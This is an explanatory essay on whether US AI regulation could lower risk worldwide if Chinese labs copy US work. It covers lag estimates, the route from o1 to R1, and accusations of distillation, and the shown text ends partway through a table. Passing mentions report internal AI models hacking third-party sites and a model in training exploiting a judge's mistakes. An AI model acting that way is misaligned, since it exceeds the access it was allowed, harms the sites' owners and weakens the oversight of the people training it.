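# If other countries copy US AI work, can US rules reduce AI risk worldwide?

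## What is the argument, and who has made it?

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from a few US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some people want the US government to impose safety rules on these companies, but a US statute would not bind a lab in Beijing. The dangers they have in mind, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or systems that escape human control, would cross borders. One response is that foreign developers, especially Chinese ones, mostly reproduce what US labs have already done. If so, US rules would affect AI development well beyond US jurisdiction, because any changes they made to American work would later show up in other countries' work.

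In this debate, the leader is the country or lab with the most capable AI systems. A follower reaches similar capability later, and the lag is the time in between. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. In practice, the debate is about large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Standard-setting means making the rules that developers follow, including binding laws, technical standards, and norms that labs adopt voluntarily.

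### The premises

Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Followers copy the techniques of US labs.
2. Followers would not soon advance on their own if US labs gave them nothing new to copy.
3. US rules change what US labs do.
4. Followers inherit that change.
5. The change, once inherited, lowers the risk from AI worldwide.

When the argument became common in 2023, it was easy to believe that other countries were copying US AI work, because US labs had published so much of their research. Welch and Schneider (2023), introducing an interview on AI policy in *AI's Regulatory Future*, wrote that China would keep its access to leading results even if US researchers stopped collaborating, since those results "live on the internet for everyone in the world to access". The extreme form of the premise is pure replication, in which followers only reproduce what US labs have already done.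 The argument doesn't require this, and would still work if a follower invented a fair amount at home but took its main methods from abroad.

A follower might be able to manage alone, since a lab may copy simply because copying is cheap. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese AI, gave roughly this explanation in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* in June 2023. He said labs at Alibaba and Tencent had revenue targets to meet, so they put people and money into something like OpenAI's GPT-3 only once the "trajectory has already been established". He also thought they were missing conceptual and engineering advances, which more money would not automatically supply. The difference between these two reasons matters for the argument because revenue targets can change in a year if a government or an investor decides they should, whereas a shortage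 of original research probably takes longer to fix.

The premise that rules change what US labs do seems plausible, since rules have changed what companies do in other industries. *Regulate or Compete*, a 2023 newsletter post from Navigating AI Risks, gives two examples. Car safety requirements pushed manufacturers towards airbags and antilock brakes, and after US law limited what cardholders owed for fraud, payment networks built some of the first commercial neural networks to detect it. But an AI lab might be able to leave American jurisdiction, while a carmaker cannot easily leave the American market. According to *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, the case for US regulation depends on two open questions: whether labs could leave, and how far US rules would apply outside the country.

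The argument depends mostly on inheritance, meaning that foreign labs take on some effects of US rules when they copy US work. These labs can copy a published method or imitate a released product, but they can't easily copy a test that a US lab ran privately or a decision not to release something. Inheritance can happen even if the labs' own governments do nothing. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a different route, in which foreign governments use one jurisdiction's law as a blueprint for their own.

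Slower or different AI development is not automatically safer. In May 2023, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, posted an extract from a *Foreign Affairs* essay warning that Beijing's desire to hasten progress had invited disaster before and might do so again with AI (CNAS 2023). If that is right, a US slowdown that tempted Chinese labs to race to take the lead could leave the world worse off, even if every US lab behaved well.

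### Three conclusions

The most modest conclusion, the lead claim, is that the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead. This requires followers to be far enough behind, or dependent enough, that they can't overtake US labs while those labs work on compliance. It does not require followers to inherit anything, and it can be defended without assuming that they copy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* defends it by arguing that the effect of safety rules on the race would be "so small that even the sign is uncertain". Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that regulation tends to ratchet upwards, as it did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so a light rule today is a poor guide to the burden later. The two posts disagree mainly about how burdensome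 regulation would be, although the reply also mentions industrial espionage, one way foreign labs can obtain US work.

The pace claim is that if US rules slow US labs, followers slow as well. If this is fully true, the lead claim is true too, since the gap between two parties who slow down together stays about the same. But the lead claim can be true without the pace claim. Suppose the United States has a three-year lead and loses one year of it by regulating, while Chinese labs continue at full speed. The United States is still ahead, which could satisfy a senator worried about losing a race, but the rules have done nothing to reduce the risk from Chinese labs.

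The direction claim is that if US rules change what US labs build, followers will build that too. A rule can do this without slowing anyone down. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* recommends several such measures, which it calls "speed-orthogonal": liability, reporting of training runs, and reporting of incidents. Because these measures don't slow US labs, they can make Chinese systems safer through copying only if Chinese labs adopt what US labs start doing differently. A bare cap on the size of training runs, by contrast, might delay everyone, but followers would then build the same kind of system later. Evidence for the pace claim is therefore not evidence for the direction claim, although people who make the argument in conversation often shift from one to the other.

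### The worry about China, and the *Foreign Affairs* reply

In 2023 the argument was mostly a reply to the claim that China would benefit from US regulation, a standard objection when Congress was holding hearings on AI that spring. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Ding collected three examples of this objection. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told senators in May that one "peril" was to slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur, said the same month that the United States was in "a relatively precarious position" and had to move fastest. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had said in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation".

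The three disagreed. Schmidt treated Chinese progress as a reason to hold off on regulation. In a longer version of his remark, reprinted by Navigating AI Risks, he proposed waiting until something bad happened and working out the regulation then. Altman treated Chinese progress as a concern to keep in mind while regulating. He asked for regulation at the same hearing where he warned about China, and O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*, reported him telling Congress that government intervention "will be critical".

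Toner, Xiao and Ding answered in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, which *Foreign Affairs* published on 2 June 2023. Toner was at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET's summary of her position, the fears are overblown because Chinese AI development lags behind and relies heavily on American research and technology. Much of the essay argues that particular Chinese systems were less impressive than they seemed. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had announced that WuDao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters (the numbers inside a model that determine how it processes information) as GPT-3, but it reached that count by combining several models. Baidu launched Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT, with prerecorded demonstrations. Toner, Xiao and Ding found 17 Chinese LLMs that used chips from the US firm Nvidia and only three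 built with Chinese-made chips. They added that censorship and demanding domestic AI rules were already holding Chinese developers back.

They conclude that an exaggerated view of China's AI abilities should not stop the United States from regulating, and they also doubt that regulation would slow US innovation. Ding presented the same conclusion about regulation to the Senate Intelligence Committee that September, in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023). Ding said claims that US regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water", and listed reliance on Western labs to open up new paradigms among the causes of China's lag.

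The essay also makes the pace claim, but only in one sentence. After noting that Chinese AI work depends a great deal on "reproducing and tweaking research published abroad", it says that if innovation slowed elsewhere, Chinese LLM efforts, "like a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream", would "likely" slow too. The sentence covers a slowdown from any cause, and the essay doesn't go on to say that regulation would produce one. The cyclist comparison has since been repeated more than it perhaps deserved. If the leading developers slowed down, whether Chinese developers also slowed or overtook them would depend on how capable the Chinese developers were by then.

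The essay does not make the direction claim. If anything, its passages on Chinese regulation are in tension with it. Toner, Xiao and Ding write that Beijing regulated first, with rules on generative AI that took effect in January 2023 and an April draft that would have made developers verify the accuracy of their training data. They name regulation as the area where the United States most risked falling behind. The Chinese developers they describe are subject to domestic constraints, some of which have no American counterpart.

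Ding came closer to the direction claim in his June interview, though neither of his examples involved a US law. Asked whether Chinese concern about bias and fairness in AI was a response to the Western debate or had arisen independently, he said that much of it came from "the diffusion of norms from Western organizations". He thought concern about privacy came from the Chinese public instead, and cited an investigation of how algorithms set punishing schedules for delivery drivers.

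### The Senate hearing of July 2023

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the bluntest statement of the copying premise on 25 July 2023, in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Senator Richard Blumenthal had asked which countries were closest to the United States in developing AI, and Russell put the United Kingdom first. He thought Americans had slightly overstated the threat from China, where he had talked a month earlier to the main institutions working on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at everything that matters). He said Chinese developers had "mostly been building copycat systems" that were not nearly as good as what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were producing. "But the intent is definitely there," he added. He said China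 had publicly stated its goal of leading the world and was probably investing more public money than the United States, though less private money.

By saying "mostly", Russell left room for exceptions, and he named one. He said Chinese firms were extremely good at recognising voices, faces and the way people walk, and he thought state security was the main customer for about 40 of the 50 leading AI start-ups honoured at an event he attended in Tianjin. He also gave a reason to expect dependence to last a while, saying that numerical publication targets were ruining a pretty good academic sector by leaving researchers no freedom to think hard about the most important problems. He favoured strict rules, including the forced recall of systems that break them, arguing that a harmful AI system is simply not good AI. But he did not discuss the reach of US rules, so people who cite "copycat systems"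 as support for the pace claim or the direction claim are adding a step to his argument.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, was sitting beside him and argued instead that mandatory safety rules should be international, perhaps through the United Nations. "We need to agree with China on these safety measures", he said. He reasoned that a rogue actor, even an American one, could do the dangerous work in a country without rules, and that both computer and biological viruses cross borders. His argument is compatible with the premise that other countries copy US work, but it suggests that copying would not be enough, since a norm that spreads by imitation reaches only the labs that choose to adopt it, and the people Bengio worried about wouldn't.

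The third witness, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, made a conditional version of the lead claim. He said that controls on the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the security of finished models, would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". This creates a tension for supporters of the wider argument, because protecting the US lead is a reason to close the channels through which followers learn, while followers need at least some of those channels open to inherit American safety work. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, for example, suggests protecting the lead by restricting the publication of research and the sharing of model weights.

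### The argument in 2026

In June 2023 Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that China trailed by "years, not months". By 2026 the best Chinese models trailed "by several months or more", according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. People still make the objection that Toner, Xiao and Ding were answering, that regulation would help China catch up. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz warning against "European style regulations". It also quotes advertisements that supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and told viewers not to let China get the upper hand. In May 2026 Anthropic published its own account of what it would take to keep America ahead, centred on export controls on chips.

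A run of accidents revived the pace claim. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked third-party sites. The Center for American Progress recounts that each company paused training for a time, and that Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable mechanism for "coordinated pacing" across the industry. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) doubted that China would join in, arguing that a country which has nearly closed the gap has little reason to agree to slow down. Alvin Wang Graylin, a guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, said that one of the biggest misunderstandings in the field is the belief that China would press on and win if America slowed down. Governments had already taken a first step toward Bengio's approach. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas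 for AI Governance* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" about keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors.

The plainest statement of the pace claim comes from this period, in *America First*, a Substack post written after the July incidents. It starts by noting that some people hold two inconsistent views, that China will overtake the United States if US labs slow down and that Chinese progress comes from copying American models. If the copying is real, the post suggests, then pacing US labs alone might slow AI progress everywhere, "No treaty required." The post also credits Chinese labs with several techniques that US labs have since made central to their own models, so its argument does not depend on Chinese labs only copying. It calls the whole argument speculative and not well grounded in evidence. It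 says the missing figure is the share of any new foreign model that derives from what US models had already shown in public.

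## How does AI know-how pass from a leading lab to its followers?

A lab can learn from a competitor by reading its papers, hiring its staff, downloading its models, training on their answers or stealing its files. It can also learn just by seeing that something works. The US government has much more control over some of these routes than others, and what a follower gets depends on the route. A follower that copies a training method still has to train its own model, and makes its own choices along the way. If it gets a finished model instead, it has all of that model's abilities at once, but may learn little about how to build the next one.

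### Published research

AI researchers usually post their papers online before peer review, often with code, and others start building on the work straight away. Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment told Welch and Schneider that companies accepted this openness because a reputation for good research attracts talent, and because for years the results were hard to sell. His colleague Matt Sheehan said that anyone with basic coding skills, computing power and data can reproduce a published result.

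A paper passes on a method, but making it work can take much longer than reading about it. Jeffrey Ding estimated that Chinese labs needed one and a half to two years to match GPT-3. He also reviewed 26 large language models for a report on Chinese work from 2020 to 2022, and found nothing like InstructGPT, the OpenAI project that used human feedback to make GPT-3's answers more useful and less toxic. The principle seemed obvious to him, but he suspected that applying it took a lot of tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a job and seldom write down. He thought this was "very hard to discern" from a paper. He was guessing, and his review ended in the same year that OpenAI published the method, so some labs may not have tried it yet.

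The US government can't withdraw a paper once it is online. Pouget thought governments might attach publication limits to research they pay for, although these would not cover research that companies fund themselves. Companies were already sharing less of their research for commercial reasons. By early 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was complaining about "freeloaders", including nation states, who read the field's research without contributing to it.

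### People

A researcher who changes jobs can take much of what published papers leave out. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says that a lab's secrets about training often amount to a few sentences, and that researchers frequently carry them in their heads between companies and countries. The researcher can't bring the old employer's chips, though, and can't legally bring its data.

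A new hire can pass on a technique within weeks, but a research community takes years to build. Microsoft opened a research lab in Beijing in the late 1990s, when few Americans saw China as a technological competitor. According to Sheehan, many future founders and technical leaders of China's internet and AI companies trained there.

Researchers also move from China to the US. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, cites a 2022 count in which about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at US institutions had taken their first degrees in China. He considers them a security risk because Chinese law requires citizens to help the state's intelligence services. The US government can vet researchers or refuse them visas, but those it turns away may take their skills to Chinese labs.

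### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and modify it. This gives followers the model's full capability on the day of release, even if they could never have afforded to train it. Labs usually don't release the training data or the full training recipe, so a developer that relies on downloads has to wait for somebody else to release a better model.

For a long time the standard open models were Llama, from the US company Meta, and Chinese developers built on them too. But Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow testifying to a House committee, said that Alibaba's Qwen models had overtaken Llama in popularity and that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Most of the best American models are closed, so US firms now get a good deal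 of Chinese work through open models. The US government could restrict future American releases, but it could not recall the copies that people already have.

### Demonstration, and the path from o1 to R1

Competitors can learn from a new product that a goal is within reach and roughly what kind of approach works. This can help them a lot even if the developer explains nothing else, because they no longer have to wonder whether their money will be wasted. Jeffrey Ding described this effect when he remarked that Chinese labs invested once a trajectory was established. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are a well-documented example.

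In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that worked through a problem in a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a model earns rewards for good answers. It also reported that o1 did better with more of this training and with more time to work on each question. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training data, the way it rewarded answers, or the model's weights. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that users also could not see o1's reasoning steps.

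DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1 four months later, published the weights, and let users read the reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gave the peer-reviewed account in *Nature*, and the same team's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has more of the details. The team started from V3-Base, a DeepSeek model that had learned to predict text but had no special training in reasoning. They gave it problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. For each problem the model produced 16 attempts, and the program rewarded the correct ones. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

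advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the correct ones. On a hard problem, where few attempts succeed, each success has a larger advantage.

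The team trained R1-Zero without showing it any worked solutions, yet its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew longer, and it began checking its own work and trying alternatives. Its answers were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-argument, so the team trained a more readable model, R1.

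DeepSeek already had part of R1's training method before it saw o1. Its researchers had proposed the group comparison, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in February 2024 as a simpler alternative to proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers had published in 2017. GRPO removes the second model that PPO normally needs, which is about as large as the one being trained and estimates how well an answer is going. Part of R1 therefore came from American research that had been public for seven years.

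DeepSeek had to find out other parts for itself. The team decided not to use a neural network to judge answers to the reasoning problems, because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. They also tested PPO on a smaller model. With the default settings in most open-source code, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but it nearly caught up when they changed one of those settings from 0.95 to 1.0. Somebody who had read only the published method could easily have concluded that PPO didn't work. This is the sort of engineering detail that Jeffrey Ding had in mind. Now that DeepSeek has published it, other labs don't have to rediscover it.

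OpenAI has not said how it handled the same choices, so R1 may have reached a similar capability by a different method. We also can't infer how long the work took from the four months between the releases, because DeepSeek had GRPO before o1 came out. o1 most clearly gave DeepSeek confidence that this kind of training was worth doing on a large scale. A US rule that held back o1 would have delayed that signal, but DeepSeek would still have had GRPO.

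### How distillation works

Distillation is more direct, because the follower trains on answers from the leader's own model. A developer writes or generates a large set of prompts and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher. The developer saves the answers, throws out the bad ones, and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. Training adjusts the student's parameters so that it becomes more likely to produce the teacher's words in response to similar prompts. The developer doesn't need access to the teacher's parameters.

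Distillation has many ordinary uses. Google researchers developed an early version in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and Google now makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. A company that owns both models can train the student on the probability the teacher assigns to every possible answer. A competitor that pays for access through a commercial service usually gets only text, so its student learns less from each example.

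A student model can match its teacher on tasks that the prompts covered well, especially if the answers show all the working. It tends to fall short where the prompts were thin, where the teacher's reasoning was hidden, or where the student is not capable enough to reproduce what it was shown. For example, the first stage of training DeepSeek's R1 was a small distillation from R1-Zero. DeepSeek took several thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had human annotators and language models tidy them up, and trained V3-Base on them. The student scored 59.0 per cent on the AIME, far above V3-Base's 15.6 but well short of the teacher's 77.9. On a test of following instructions it beat the teacher by 71.7 to 46.6, probably because the tidied examples were clearer than R1-Zero's usual output. DeepSeek attributed the weaker mathematics to the small number of examples, and a round of reinforcement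 learning raised the AIME score to 74.0.

With enough examples, distillation can pass on a lot of know-how. DeepSeek later distilled R1 into smaller models, including versions of Qwen and Llama. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that in DeepSeek's own tests, one of the Qwen versions beat OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, on every benchmark. Still, distillation can't reproduce an entire frontier model. Toner describes it as one part of a longer process, in which it lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of its own work. The developer still needs a capable student model and the computing power to train it.

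### Accusations against Chinese labs

US companies accuse Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission. The dispute started in January 2025, when journalists reported that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI models. That April, the House Select Committee on China called unlawful distillation "highly likely".

DeepSeek's researchers replied during peer review that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They accepted that V3-Base had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web. The technical report adds that some web pages in the training data contained a "significant number" of answers from OpenAI models, from which V3-Base may have learned indirectly. It also says DeepSeek did not deliberately add such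 answers in the final phase of that training.

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, said he could not be certain that R1 had used no OpenAI examples. But other labs had tried the recipe, and their results suggested that it was good enough to work without them. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found the denial as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication. Neither could check the training data, which DeepSeek has not released. DeepSeek's two statements also don't cover the origin of some non-reasoning examples that R1 reused from the later training of DeepSeek's V3 chatbot.

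Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. He cites DeepSeek's paper to claim that it used outside data and to estimate that its researchers probably collected a few thousand samples through a few accounts. But according to the paper, the several thousand examples came from R1-Zero, so it doesn't support him on this. He also notes that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, which is consistent with deliberate distillation but also with training on many ChatGPT answers from the web. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it. R1's reasoning ability probably did not depend on OpenAI's outputs, though V3 may have benefited from them.

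The accusations made in 2026 are broader and more detailed. In a 12 February memo to the House committee, summarised by Mahmood, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of running "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to extract its models' abilities. OpenAI said they had moved beyond collecting answers and were also using its models to filter data and replace human feedback. Google published a report on distillation the same day. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of having more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

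Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and says the labs gained access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. It says it identified the labs from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, matching reports from other companies. Much of the traffic concerned coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, and write out the reasoning behind answers that were already complete. This gets around the hiding of Claude's original reasoning, although the reconstruction may not match it. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so copying can begin almost as soon as a product is on sale.

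All of these accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic has a further interest because it lobbies for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and it argues in its post that distillation strengthens the case for them. The post describes the evidence but doesn't include the underlying records or a response from the three labs. DeepSeek's statement to the referees was about R1 and OpenAI, so it doesn't address the charge about Claude. Still, Toner says there is strong evidence that Chinese companies are distilling American models. Most of the disagreement is about how much this helps them.

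At the House committee's hearing on 16 April, its chairman, John Moolenaar, was sure that distillation helped a lot, saying that Chinese companies "rely on Western AI models to develop their own" (quoted in Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*). Mahmood agreed, and argued that distillation may explain why Chinese models have consistently stayed a few months behind American ones, which would be unlikely if Chinese labs worked independently. But the gap would also be steady if Chinese labs were following published research or copying the general approach of each new US product. The steady gap is therefore better evidence of dependence on US labs in general than of distillation, and Mahmood concedes that the effect of distillation is hard to estimate.

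Chan told the same hearing that distillation was serious but did not fully explain Chinese progress. He said it can improve a model only to a limited extent, and pointed to original Chinese research that American researchers recognise. Six days later Toner told senators that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the main reason Chinese labs could follow so closely. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, gives Chinese talent some credit but puts much more weight on distillation and access to American chips. It cites a former researcher at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who said that Chinese labs use distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines. This account is useful because it comes from inside the Chinese industry, though it doesn't show how far behind the labs would be without distillation.

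The number of exchanges doesn't settle the question either. DeepSeek's 150,000 are less than one per cent of the total that Anthropic reports, but even a small campaign could matter if it was aimed at the right weakness. Several thousand well-chosen examples were enough to raise V3-Base's mathematics score by 43 percentage points.

The student's developer chooses the prompts, which matters for the direction claim because the developer can copy the behaviour it wants from an American model and leave out the rest. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to write censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects. Anthropic also expects that models built this way will probably lose the original's safeguards.

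The US government has some influence over this route, but the companies have to do most of the policing. At present the labs' main complaint is breach of contract. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The Act would set up a process for deterring such copying, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*. Companies can close suspicious accounts, but resellers open new ones, and Toner warns that stricter screening would also block legitimate customers.

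### Theft

Someone who steals a model's weights immediately gets everything the model can do without paying to train it, and can retrain it to remove any unwanted behaviour. A leading model's weights probably take up several terabytes, so smuggling them out would be awkward but not impossible. Anthropic's security chief said in 2023 that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the file containing the company's model weights.

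Thieves have also taken technical details and data from AI companies. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how it develops its technology. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than two thousand pages of the company's AI secrets, many of them about its chips and data centres. According to Mahmood, Ding had told a Chinese chat group that they only needed to replicate Google's computing platform and upgrade it. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US labs. Toner lists all three cases but does not attribute the OpenAI or Mercor breaches to China. None of the three involved a frontier model's weights. Mahmood cites a report that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal such weights, but he gives no specific case.

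The US government can do more about theft than about most of the other routes, because theft is already a crime and governments have experience catching spies. But it may not be doing enough. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Two years earlier, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found many areas where labs could improve their security immediately.

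Toner argues that the information governments and the public most need about AI risks, such as test results and a developer's reasons for thinking a model is safe, overlaps very little with the secrets labs have to protect. If she is right, US labs could guard their weights and training methods much more closely and still publish the safety work they want foreign labs to copy.

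## How much foreign AI work is copied from the United States?

Foreign labs have many ways to learn from US labs, but nobody has directly measured how much of their work comes from the United States. Researchers have mostly measured how far foreign labs lag behind US labs, which is easier. The origins of particular methods offer some further evidence.

### Chinese models from 2020 to 2022

In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, Ding and Xiao (2023) studied 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. They chose the most significant ones by number of parameters and the computing power used to train them. For each model, they recorded the developers, funding, data, chips and scores on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. They also interviewed researchers at leading Chinese labs.

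Chinese labs matched GPT-3's number of parameters within a year. OpenAI announced GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020, and Huawei's PanGu-α followed in April 2021 with 207 billion. But Huawei's researchers stopped training early and used only about a fifth as much computing power as OpenAI had. The first model in the sample to match GPT-3 on computing power was Inspur's Yuan 1.0, in October 2021, 17 months after GPT-3. That gap is close to Ding's estimate of one and a half to two years, which he based on benchmark scores.

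Most of the models ran on American hardware. Seventeen used Nvidia chips and three used only Chinese ones, the same counts as in the *Foreign Affairs* essay. The developers of the other six did not say whose chips they used. Chinese researchers relied on American software too. Ding cited a 2021 survey of people working on computer vision, in which only about 3 per cent said they would use a Chinese framework instead of the American ones. None of this shows copying, however. A lab can do original research on imported chips, as US labs do on chips made in Taiwan.

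The labs' choice of projects is better evidence. Inspur's researchers compared Yuan's training with GPT-3's. The developers of CogView, an image generator, measured it against OpenAI's DALL-E. Another model, Taiyi, was a Chinese version of Stable Diffusion, which came from Europe. But the sample doesn't suggest that the labs only copied. The English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a record on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, and Ding and Xiao describe CogVideo as the first large open-source model for turning text into video. Several models also had foreign co-developers, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Microsoft's research lab in Asia, so it is hard to say who was copying whom.

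Ding and Xiao concluded that the best Chinese models were not far behind Western ones. Two months later, in a *Foreign Affairs* essay with Toner, they stressed that many Chinese models were weak. Both descriptions fit a lag of about two years, which can sound short or long depending on the argument.

### The lag in 2025 and 2026

From 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese AI models lagged the best US models by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch compared the models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. For each day in the period, Epoch took the best Chinese model released so far and measured how long it had been since the best US model was no better, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag ranged from four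 to 14 months, and the longest ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4.

At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released that April. In later figures from Epoch AI, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores just above o3, and its successor, K2.6, scores just above GPT-5. Going by release dates, Chinese labs took 14 months to pass GPT-4, about nine to pass o3 and about eight to pass GPT-5. The last two lags are rough estimates, because the Kimi models' leads are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

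Epoch has also compared open-weight models with the best models of any kind. From January to May 2026, the open models were four months behind on average. The highest-scoring open models in that period were Chinese and the leading closed ones were American, so this is roughly another estimate of China's lag. But Epoch used a generous test. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the leading model's, the lag grows to six months.

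Epoch thinks even this may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. US labs also don't always release their most capable models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best US models by four to seven months in hacking skills. The two open models it tested were both Chinese: GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best US models released four months before it. AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only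 as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old US model that had not been the best even when it was new, so AISI's range probably understates DeepSeek's lag.

The gap in hacking skills narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI had found for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. But AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, and doesn't claim to know whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that two US models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. For capabilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the lag at four to eight months, using other organisations' data.

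For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, some people thought Chinese AI no longer lagged behind American AI. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, and according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. K3's results were more mixed across the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own announcement. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

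By late November, estimates of the gap had gone back up. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch report that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the gap could reach nine months.

| Estimate | Period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | 2020–2022 | Chinese models with GPT-3 | 18–24 months |
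| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Best Chinese with best US models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average |
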